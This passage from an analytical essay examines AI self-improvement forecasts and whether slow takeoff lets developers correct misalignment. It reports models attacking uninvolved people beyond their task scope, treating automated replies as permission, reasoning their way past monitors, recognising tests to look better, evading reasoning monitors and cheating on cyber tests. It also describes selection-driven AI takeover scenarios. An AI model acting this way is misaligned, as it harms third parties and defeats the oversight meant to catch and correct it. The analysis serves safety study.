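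If each generation takes half as long as the one before (6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on), the total time never exceeds 12 months, so even a fixed gain per generation would add up to an infinite gain within a year. The explosive cases therefore depend on the generation time shrinking towards zero. Ord expects faster-than-exponential progress to end when the generation time can't get any shorter. Eth and Davidson also count training time as an obstacle, but suggest that better algorithms could repeatedly shorten training runs.

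Ord's argument makes the most extreme takeoffs less likely, but it offers little support for a plateau. An AI system that doubled in quality every three months, and could never double faster, would still be 16 times as good after a year. Ord also accepts that the growth could be the early part of an S-shaped curve, but he points out that the curve could flatten many orders of magnitude above the starting point.

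### Thorstad's case against an explosion

David Thorstad, another philosopher, argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that nobody has given strong enough evidence for a runaway loop. Riley Harris summarises his reasons. The best known is that ideas get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but by one leading estimate their research productivity fell eighteenfold.

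Even in that example, ideas can get much harder to find without getting harder fast enough to stop a runaway loop. If productivity fell eighteenfold while the pace stayed the same, research effort must have grown about eighteenfold, which is a little over four doublings. Over the same 43 years, the number of transistors doubled more than twenty times. That is roughly five doublings of output for each doubling of effort, or an r of about 5, far above the threshold of 1.

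Thorstad's reply works better against this calculation than against the original question, because a chip with twice as many transistors isn't twice as good at designing chips. He cites research finding that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. This objection matters less for the model above, in which S is the amount of research the chips can do. If a more efficient program lets a company run twice as many AI researchers, the workforce doubles even if none of them gets cleverer.

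Thorstad also argues that any part of AI research that is hard to speed up will limit how much the whole process can speed up. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, five for thinking and writing code and five for waiting while experiments run. If AI does the thinking and coding ten times as fast, the project takes five and a half weeks, which is only 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did that work instantly, the project would be only twice as fast.

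A commenter on Harris's summary replied that the inputs can often replace one another. Researchers short of data can look for algorithms that need less of it, and those short of ideas can train a bigger model. In the ten-week example, they could also choose smaller experiments. Substitution has limits, but it makes a fixed bottleneck less likely. Another commenter noted that standard growth models can produce runaway growth even with strong diminishing returns. A defender of the paper answered that Thorstad doesn't consider diminishing returns decisive and only wants a strong argument that something overcomes them. That was a reasonable demand when there was hardly any evidence from AI companies.

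### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

In September 2026 the futurist Ramez Naam used such evidence to argue, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, that the loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. On one reading of this estimate, each 1% improvement in AI leads to a further 0.1% to 0.2% through AI's own research, which leads to a still smaller gain, and so on. The whole chain then adds about 11% to 25% to the progress that comes from other sources.

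*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises Naam's reasoning. OpenAI's data show that AI can automate only short pieces of research. Because of diminishing returns, each gain in ability adds less speed than the last, and faster progress would need exponentially more compute and money. Naam also saw no sign yet that AI progress was speeding up. Smith reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar but milder conclusion: AI progress has sped up, but each unit of progress costs more than the last. Their model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

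Naam expects "incredibly rapid AI progress by the standards of nearly any other technology" rather than a plateau, and warns that he could be the next forecaster to underestimate the pace. Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, had taken a similar position in the spring. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026), he argued that self-improvement is real but won't lead to a fast takeoff, though he still expected a year or more of rapid progress at the leading companies.

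Naam's argument is strongest on how much research AI can do alone, where OpenAI's own figures support him. But his claim that there was no sign of acceleration no longer held up less than six weeks later.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

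METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

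METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80% of it. It was confident that the most obvious alternative, faster growth in training compute, was not the cause, but it thought other factors had probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025. AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". People were still needed, so the simple model in which AI does all the research did not yet apply.

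The assessment's biggest weakness is that outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic was free to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The missing material includes METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That finding would be a strong reply to Thorstad and Naam if they could see the analysis behind it.

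Bot Mutiny mentions several smaller problems. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed the work. The tests behind the index are becoming too easy for the best models.

Mowshowitz concedes that someone could argue from the public models alone that Claude Mythos was a one-off jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Anthropic's unreleased models make that argument hard to maintain, and including the latest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. Ryan Greenblatt, who follows AI closely, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

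Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is met when progress is about twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much and AI is a plausible cause. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

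### What Google DeepMind reported

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind had looked for a similar effect in its own work and found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. DeepMind's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One of its models, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

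In an interview published on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's senior leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in DeepMind's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. An executive explaining successful releases has reason to exaggerate the role of self-improvement, so the October figures deserve more weight than his remark. But the situation may also have changed since October, because AI companies now release new models every few weeks.

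The two statements could also both be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress would slow without AI's help, and that help could be keeping DeepMind's index rising at its old rate. Naam argues that better AI may be necessary just to maintain the pace. AI would then be contributing a great deal to progress without speeding it up, and its contribution would not be visible from an index of ability alone.

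DeepMind's result also fits a less publicised METR figure. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up since October 2025 was 1.4 instead of 1.9. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said the difference might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to tests than its rivals do. It could also be that Anthropic is getting more out of its AI researchers than other companies are.

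### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling in the pace of AI progress implies an enormous change in how fast researchers work. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the assessment. AI progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. If each used to supply half of the progress, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast, because three halves plus one half make two. Cotra uses a range of two to three for this speedup.

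Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of their product. Tripling that rate without more compute therefore takes nine times as much labour, and her range of two to three becomes about four to nine. She raises the estimate to roughly tenfold to account for the easy ideas that researchers have already used up during several months of AI-driven acceleration. She compares a tenfold gain to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

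The result is very sensitive to METR's estimate. If algorithms and compute used to contribute equally, an overall speed-up of 1.3 requires algorithms to improve 1.6 times as fast and labour to grow about 2.6-fold. A speed-up of 3 requires labour to grow 25-fold. Kwa (2026), also of METR, used a different method in July, before the assessment. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa calculated that coding agents alone must have made researchers more than twice as productive, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. He added that some of his colleagues disagreed.

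If AI keeps speeding up the research that improves AI, the acceleration compounds, and Cotra finds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She is right to call it naive, because with fixed compute for experiments, the pace of algorithmic progress grows only with the square root of research labour. If a ninefold increase in labour has tripled the pace, Anthropic would need another ninefold increase to triple it again, and more if ideas keep getting harder to find. The extrapolation works only if better models can keep supplying increases of that size within months.

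### Patel's replies to the sceptics

Dwarkesh Patel, who in December 2025 still expected AGI to take a decade or two, now expects superintelligence by 2030. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) attributes the change to AI's progress in mathematics. In two years, AI went from struggling with high-school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He thinks AI research resembles the part of mathematics that AI is best at, because researchers can measure whether a change makes training more efficient. They can make progress by patiently trying combinations of known ideas and rarely need a new theory. Unlike mathematicians, who value understanding for its own sake, AI companies are content with a method that works.

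He also points to how much AI the companies already use. The heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 worth by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. These figures show how fast companies are handing work to AI, but not how much this speeds up the research. Spending seven times as much on agents probably doesn't bring seven times as many discoveries.

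In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers a reader who uses AI every day at work and sees no sign of such self-improvement. He agrees that AI is worse than people at almost everything, and says that GPT-6 still can't edit his videos. But he argues that AI doesn't need to be good at most jobs to speed up AI research, and that if it becomes excellent at that one job, its research could produce models that are good at the others. This is a strong answer to anyone who infers a plateau from AI's poor office work. It also means that Epoch AI's tests on its staff's tasks could keep showing a large gap until shortly before the gap closes.

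Another critic, Cindy Wu, objected that someone first has to turn a vague goal such as intelligence into a measure that AI can't game, and that this is most of the work. Patel replied that good measures already exist. Researchers can check how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters a new video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. He added that methods built for one purpose often prove useful for many others. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, and it now also generates images. Reasoning models began with school mathematics and simple programming.

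Wu also said that the hard part is the data. In an experiment, Patel and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, had compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better designs did. This seems to support Wu, but the main improvements in data came from better filtering and better synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers can make these improvements without expertise in other fields, and automated researchers could presumably do the same.

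Patel is right that AI research is easier to check than most work, but his measures are less complete than he suggests. A model can get better at predicting text without becoming much more useful, and a company that rewards its AI for mastering video games may get a system that is good at little else. Also, while an automated mathematician can try a proof a thousand times for little money, no company can afford a thousand full-sized training runs to find out which idea works best at that scale.

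### Data and assumptions

More data could settle some of these disputes, such as whether AI progress has sped up across the industry or mainly at Anthropic, and what share of research tasks AI can complete alone. Anthropic could narrow the dispute over bottlenecks by publishing more of what METR saw. Another year of scores would also help, because twelve months of data is too little to distinguish a lasting change of pace from a one-off jump.

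Other disagreements would remain even if everyone had the same data. Cotra's tenfold figure depends on how well extra labour can replace experiments. Eth and Davidson's estimate depends on whether a ratio from years when people did the research still holds when AI does it. Patel assumes that skill at AI research will carry over to everything else. All of these concern what happens once AI does nearly all the research, which is not yet the case at any company.

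Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) shows how much can depend on such assumptions. In November he brought together Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Erdil gives a 10% to 20% chance that better software alone will set off an explosion within three years, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence that AI could keep making huge gains with fixed compute and a roughly fixed supply of real-world data. Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as inefficient use of data to disappear fairly quickly once AI does the research.

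They disagree about whether there will be an explosion, but neither forecasts a plateau. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, and he expects that within a year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Naam and Lambert also expect rapid progress without an explosion. An accelerationist arguing for a plateau can use their reasons for doubting a runaway loop, but still has to explain why ordinary progress, with more chips and AI's help, would stop below human level.

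## Whether slow progress keeps AI aligned

Even if AI keeps improving, it may do so slowly enough for developers to correct its faults as they go. This is the most serious reason to expect a slow takeoff to end well, since people made aircraft and surgery much safer in roughly this way. In 2026, AI companies and outside testers caught and investigated some alarming misbehaviour. But some of the newest models also treat a situation as a possible test more often, which makes it hard to tell whether the faults have gone.

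### The error-correction argument

The argument has five premises:

1. Flaws that would be dangerous in a very capable system show up earlier in weaker ones.
2. Developers notice them.
3. Developers have time to fix them before the next system arrives.
4. The fixes still work in stronger systems.
5. Developers have good reason to apply them.

OpenAI has long defended this approach, which it calls "iterative deployment". The company releases increasingly capable systems, watches how people use and misuse each one, and applies the lessons to the next. It argues that nobody can foresee every problem in a laboratory, and that a mistake with a modest system does less harm than the same mistake with a powerful one.

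Matthew Barnett argues that correction could keep working after AI surpasses people. Judging behaviour is usually easier than producing it; an editor can spot the weak chapter in a novel she could never have written. People should therefore be able to judge an AI system slightly smarter than themselves and reward it in training for behaving well. Once aligned, that system can help them judge a slightly smarter one, and so on. Barnett also points to GPT-4, which seemed to behave ethically without much difficulty. He grants that it could have been pretending, but thinks the simpler explanation is that good behaviour carries over to new situations, like much else that models learn.

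### Faults that weaker models don't show

Some of the best evidence on the first premise comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. On 28 July 2026, during a routine test of cyber skills, its security staff noticed unusual data transfers from its systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Models had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations unconnected to the test. The worst conduct came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which tried to attack an uninvolved person's software project, though AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of its task in nine of 43 runs.

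*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to find out whether this was an isolated case. Each scenario gave the model a hard security task, a stated target, and a record of earlier attempts that had all failed. The researchers counted how often the model reached the most serious step of an attack on an outsider.

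| Model | Runs that reached the most serious step | Main reason in its reasoning for holding back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
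| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |

GPT-5.5 has a perfect score in this table, but the right-hand column shows that when it held back, its reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles, which a more capable model might overcome. OpenAI's next two models in the table went further. A developer who looked only at GPT-5.5's score could have concluded that there was nothing to fix.

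The premise is partly true, though. Opus 4.8 reached the most serious step in 8% of runs, which would have been a clear warning before Mythos 5 reached it in 60%. But AISI built this test only after models had misbehaved in reality. A flaw in weaker systems may be noticeable only to people who know what to look for.

Astra's score may also be too high. In 89% of its runs, Astra correctly wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. A model that believes nothing around it is real may behave worse than it would on the open internet. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) found the same upward trend in an earlier round, at 0%, 6% and 29%, and thought this belief might explain some of Astra's conduct. They still found the conduct worrying because the attacks went beyond the task even inside the simulation.

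OpenAI got a more favourable result in its own tests, where Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Both results could be right, because AISI chose situations in which every permitted approach had already failed, and a model can break fewer rules than another in ordinary work but more when it is stuck.

Astra had also changed in a way that its attack rate doesn't measure. In the ten scenarios where it had misbehaved most in early testing, it asked for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs, which neither of its predecessors ever did. The test software always replied with the same automatic message, telling it to use its best judgement. In 44% of runs Astra treated that message as permission, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that no human had written it. Asking first is an improvement, but treating an automatic reply as permission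 is a new fault, which tests of the earlier models couldn't have revealed because those models never asked.

### Models that recognise a test

People noticed a serious fault in Mythos 5, and later Claude models hardly show it, which seems to support the error-correction argument. But Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment, because the later models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

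Counting only the runs in which a model never mentions a test wouldn't settle this, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment in 45% of its answers. The question itself may have prompted some of those answers, but the gap is too big to assume that a model which doesn't mention a test hasn't thought of one.

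A model that thinks someone is checking its alignment has a reason to behave well, so its score may be better than its conduct in real use. This mostly affects the newer Claude models. The opposite can happen when a model thinks its surroundings are fake, which is mostly a problem with Astra. It may then misbehave more than it would in real use and get a worse score. The table therefore doesn't reliably rank how safe the models are in ordinary use.

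A model's belief that its target is simulated doesn't excuse the conduct either. During the July incident, Mythos 5 described a real person as simulated and carried on. OpenAI reported that its models suspected a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic, even though that work was real.

Opus 5.5's perfect score is also limited statistically, because AISI ran it 300 times, and zero failures in 300 runs is consistent with a true failure rate of just under 1%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes the general point in a warning added in September that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

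Newer models do not always mention tests more often than older ones. When AISI checked whether models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned less often than Sonnet 4.5 that it might be in a test, although both could tell tests from real use when asked. AISI confirmed no sabotage by any of the four frontier models it checked. Better training might one day produce models that behave well without trying to guess whether they are being watched, but the results from autumn 2026 don't show that this has happened.

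### Faults that monitors miss

Companies also look for misbehaviour outside formal tests, often by having one AI system read another's actions and reasoning. This works best when a misbehaving model writes openly about what it is doing, but Mythos 5 often did not. When asked whether its target was a real person, it gave bad reasons for concluding that the target was simulated. In 12% of its answers, it argued that dates in 2026 showed the environment was artificial, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026. In others, it argued that a proper exercise would never involve attacking a stranger, so the stranger must be part of the exercise.

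Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid reason, all of which favoured carrying on with the task. They call this motivated reasoning. It is hard for a monitor to catch, because the reasoning it reads contains an apparently innocent explanation. For this reason, Anthropic's own monitor would probably not have raised the alarm in a similar incident at the company. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

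Developers can miss an incident even when they already have the record of it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched roughly 141,000 records of cyber tests and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. The search had overlooked a set of records, and in August staff found a fourth case among them, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further case as serious.

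That wider search supports the argument, since few industries could re-examine their past conduct so thoroughly. But the fourth incident went undiscovered for about seven months, and Anthropic released Mythos 5 during that time.

### Twenty flaws

Even very good detection can miss serious flaws. Suppose a system has 20 of them, and developers catch each one before release with 95% probability, independently of the others. On average, they would miss one. The chance that they catch all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

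This matters far more if a single missed flaw is fatal than if developers can repair it later. Suppose they find and fix 80% of the missed flaws in time to prevent irreversible damage. Each flaw then has only a 1% chance of escaping both checks, and the chance of catching them all rises to 82%.

| Flaws caught before release | No later repair | 80% of misses repaired in time | 95% of misses repaired in time |
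| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 1% | 44% | 82% |
| 95% | 36% | 82% | 95% |
| 99% | 82% | 96% | 99% |

Much of the disagreement about slow takeoff is over which column of the table applies. Optimists usually think of ordinary products, where a company can recall a faulty model and release a better one, while pessimists think of a system capable enough to prevent its own correction, which belongs in the column without later repair. A system can also have both repairable and unrepairable flaws. If four of the 20 flaws can't be repaired later, and developers repair 80% of those they miss at first among the other 16, the chance that every flaw is caught or repaired is about 69%.

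So far AI has mostly been like an ordinary product, in that companies run their leading models on their own servers and can withdraw them. They can't recall a model once they have published its weights, and AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. A flaw that takes seven months to discover could by then exist in copies that nobody controls.

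Real flaws are unlikely to be independent, and a model that recognises tests could hide many of them at once. In the extreme case, developers have a 95% chance of catching all 20 flaws and a 5% chance of missing all 20. That is far better than the 36% chance of catching them all if the flaws were independent, but if developers miss them, they will believe the model has no flaws when it has 20.

### How much time there is between models

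New models can come out in quick succession even during a slow takeoff. A company that releases a model every two months during a three-year takeoff will release 18 models. If a fault takes seven months to find, it could by then have passed into three successors. The length of the takeoff therefore matters less than whether the company can find and fix a fault before it releases the next model.

The intervals are short now. OpenAI published Astra's system card on 3 September, AISI published its findings on the model on 28 September, and Epoch AI had results for GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November. AISI's full investigation of the July incident took just under three months, which is quick for such careful work, and by the time AISI published it, the researchers could already include Mythos 5.1.

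Frequent releases do have an advantage, because the smaller the difference between two models, the more likely it is that fixes for one will work on the other and that any new fault will look familiar. Eighteen small steps may well be safer than three large ones if developers examine every step, but the steps they don't examine add up to a large one.

Iterative deployment also assumes that a company can study a model safely before releasing it. The incidents at AISI and Anthropic happened during testing. OpenAI has concluded that Astra meets its "critical" threshold for cyber ability, and accepts that the model needs safeguards during development as well as before deployment. Once a model can do serious damage from inside a laboratory, learning from mistakes after release comes too late to prevent that damage.

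### Whether fixes carry over to stronger models

Some simple fixes work well. When Souly and colleagues added a sentence telling Astra that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, the number of runs in which it attacked an outsider fell from 26 out of 50 to 4 out of 49. A company with millions of users still couldn't accept an 8% failure rate for conduct this serious. The researchers ran this test on the ten scenarios with the worst results, so neither figure describes Astra's usual behaviour.

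A fix can also hide a fault without removing it. Suppose a company's AI purchasing agent has learned to make the monthly figures look good, and writes in its reasoning that it will delay some invoices. The company penalises it in training whenever such a plan appears there. The agent can avoid the penalty by dropping the plan or by no longer writing it down, and in both cases the company sees no mention of it. To tell the two apart, the company needs evidence that it did not use in training, such as the invoices.

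The next model makes this harder because it may be better at working out what evidence the company has. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade monitoring of their reasoning when researchers instructed them to try. It had not seen them hide reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so the finding is evidence that they can evade monitoring, not that they intend to. Even so, a fix that depends on reading a model's reasoning is less secure than it was a year ago.

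Barnett's chain of aligned models is supposed to solve this problem, since each new judge would be nearly as capable as the system it judges. A reader who disagreed argued that, by the same reasoning, GPT-2 could supervise GPT-4 through a series of models in between. Researchers had tried a version of this, and as far as the reader remembered, it helped with chess puzzles but not with judging a chatbot's answers. The reader thought the chain might work if every model in it thought carefully about what people would want if they knew more, but doubted that GPT-4 was aligned or capable enough.

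Some evidence in AISI's study supports Barnett. The researchers took the summary that Mythos 5 had written of its own work just before the attack and added facts showing that the target was a real, unrelated person. They gave the model the edited summary, then either let it continue its task in a simulation or asked it whether the attack would harm a real person. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly that the attack would do harm and was out of scope. Yet with 16 additions it still attacked in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it disobeyed in three of 25 runs.

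Mythos 5 could therefore judge the action correctly but fail to act on that judgement, which is roughly what Barnett means when he calls judging easier than behaving. A second copy of the model, given the facts and no task to finish, might have stopped the first. But the model's answers to direct questions got worse as it went further into the task, and Anthropic's monitor would probably have accepted the excuses Mythos 5 made in the company's own incident. An AI judge seems useful when people give it independent facts and ask a precise question, but it is much less useful when it has to rely on the other model's account.

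Work is also harder to judge when it has no clear right answer. In Epoch AI's office tests, models preferred their own output to better work by people. If that preference carries over to judging safety, a chain of models could pass on mistakes instead of correcting them. Barnett's argument gives a good reason to try the method, but it doesn't show that the method will work at every step.

### Whether developers have reason to apply the fixes

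AI companies have strong reasons to fix some faults. Customers won't pay for an agent that deletes their files, and a company whose model attacks strangers can expect lawsuits and bad publicity. Anthropic reported its incidents publicly, announced an in-depth analysis of them in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and gave AISI access to records of the model's full reasoning. These steps suggest that the company cares about more than its next release.

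Companies face less commercial pressure to fix a fault when it benefits the customer. If an agent finishes a difficult job by breaking into someone else's system, the customer gets what she paid for and the system's owner is harmed. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 for finishing tasks and so favoured reasoning that allowed it to continue, though they had no detailed information about that training. If they are right, the fault is closely connected to persistence, which is one of the main things companies are trying to improve. AISI had already reported in July that it found cheating in all of its cyber ability tests.

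Competition makes this harder, because a company that spends three extra months on a fix may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, even if both would prefer that everyone waited. Regulation could give all of them the same reason to wait. Barnett thinks that society tends to regulate new technologies too heavily, and expects it to respond strongly to AI without any special campaign. A reader offered research on dangerous viruses as a counterexample. Some accelerationists rely on developers having good reasons to be careful, yet oppose the rules that would supply some of those reasons.

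A long run of harmless models can weaken those reasons too. People rarely check a calculator's arithmetic, because it has always been right. If ten releases in a row cause no disaster, a manager will find it harder to justify delaying the eleventh, and a business that now depends on AI will find it harder to switch it off. The ten releases are evidence that the methods work at that level of ability, but weaker evidence that they will work on a model that can do something new.

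### Time to align AI is not alignment

The error-correction argument shows at most that slow progress gives people time to align AI. Accelerationists sometimes make the stronger claim that slow progress itself aligns AI, as if good behaviour developed naturally while the technology matured. The time helps only if people use it to test models, understand their faults and fix them. If takeoff lasted thirty years and nobody did this work, AI systems would become more capable but keep the same faults.

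One way to defend the stronger claim is to trust competition, as Guillaume Verdon does. On this view, keeping AI aligned takes no special effort, because unreliable systems lose customers to reliable ones. Markets probably do remove many faults that customers can see. They do far less about systems that harm people other than their customers, or that behave well until they have more power, because such systems can still sell well.

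Slow progress isn't strictly necessary either. If Barnett is right that alignment is fairly easy, a takeoff of a few months might go well. If alignment is very hard, even ten years may be too short, though still better than ten months. Extra time helps most if alignment is difficult but can be solved with steady work.

Alignment also has to improve faster than the stakes rise. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic described an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, as both its best-aligned so far and probably its greatest alignment-related risk. The company compared it to an expert mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes climbers to more dangerous places. If a new model misbehaves a tenth as often as the old one, but people trust it with work where each failure does 20 times the damage, the expected harm doubles.

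### Arnold's smooth takeoff that ends badly

Raymond Arnold, who writes about AI risk, expects a bad result even if the optimists get most of what they want. He imagines a smooth takeoff in which many groups have AI and none dominates. The first very capable systems are fairly kind, defence is easier than attack, and there is an agreement to protect the Earth. He still guesses, with moderate confidence, that most biological humans would die, or die out, within about 10 to 80 years.

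The reason is selection. AI systems will build other AI systems, and some will be more inclined than others to acquire resources. Those systems will end up with more resources and build successors like themselves, whatever goals the first generation had. At first there will be enough for everybody, because the solar system is full of unused material. Once it runs out, people's welfare will depend on how systems shaped by many generations of competition treat them.

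A small difference in greed between AI systems can eventually shift a large share of resources. Suppose 1% of all AI systems are slightly greedier, so their resources grow 10% a year relative to everyone else's. They will hold half of all resources after about 48 years. That might be plenty of time to notice and react, but AI systems could think and reproduce much faster than people. If the process ran a hundred times as fast, it would take about six months.

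Arnold illustrates the temptation with the video game *Factorio*, in which a stranded engineer has to build an industrial economy to get home. When Arnold played, he tried hard not to harm the native creatures, but he kept finding their colonies on the oil he needed. He spent a long time looking for oil elsewhere and still noticed how convenient it would be if the natives were gone. An AI system with human-like kindness might face the same temptation with people for a very long time.

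One reply is that capable AI systems would foresee the problem. They would gain nothing from destroying what they value, and they might be much better than people at making binding agreements. Arnold accepts that such an agreement would be a solution, but says the systems have to make it while those that care about anything worthwhile are still strong enough to enforce it. A year's delay could amount to hundreds or thousands of years of change by their own standards.

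Another reader compared us to someone in 1712 who had seen an early steam engine and wanted to plan a good future for it. Such a person could not have foreseen radio or nuclear weapons, and a detailed plan would probably have made things worse. The reader also feared that any authority strong enough to prevent Arnold's outcome would fall into cruel hands. This is a good objection to many possible remedies, but it doesn't show that the selection process would stop by itself, and the comparison is limited because steam engines never built their own successors.

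A more direct reply is that AI may turn out to be well aligned even if nobody ever has a method that guarantees it. Arnold says his argument is instead aimed at people who expect business roughly as usual, only faster, with AI that is roughly kind. Those people have to explain what would keep later generations kind, and a longer takeoff alone isn't a sufficient explanation. They also have to consider whether people could lose their influence even if every system stayed obedient.

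The selection argument is strongest over long periods and depends on unrestrained competition. Societies sometimes restrain competition through laws, treaties and changes in moral opinion, and a smooth takeoff would leave more time to build similar restraints for AI. But these restraints would have to be built early and keep working against systems that improve much faster than the institutions responsible for the restraints.

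## Whether gradual integration keeps humanity collectively capable

Developers who correct faults as they go will still miss some, but a slow takeoff might protect people in another way. By the time a dangerous AI system appeared, banks, hospitals and police forces would already be using AI that was almost as capable. The dangerous system would face a whole civilisation equipped with AI, rather than just a few programmers who could switch it off.

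Suppose such a system tries to steal money from banks. If it is the only one of its kind, it may outwit every human security team. But if the banks have spent two years using slightly weaker AI to find and repair their security holes, it will have fewer holes to exploit, and the police can use AI to hunt for it. This defence works only if the defenders' AI is nearly as capable as the attacking system and stays on the defenders' side. People also have to remain able to give the orders, and most of the disagreement is about whether they will.

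### The case for collective strength

Balaji Srinivasan, the investor David Sacks quoted in his 2025 post, observes in *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic* that many companies have built models of similar ability. He therefore expects a "balance of power between various human/AI fusions", meaning people or groups working with AI. He calls AI "amplified intelligence" because people still have to set complex goals and verify the results, so a smarter person gets more out of the same model. Marginal Revolution published an earlier version of the argument, *Balaji on AI*, in June 2025.

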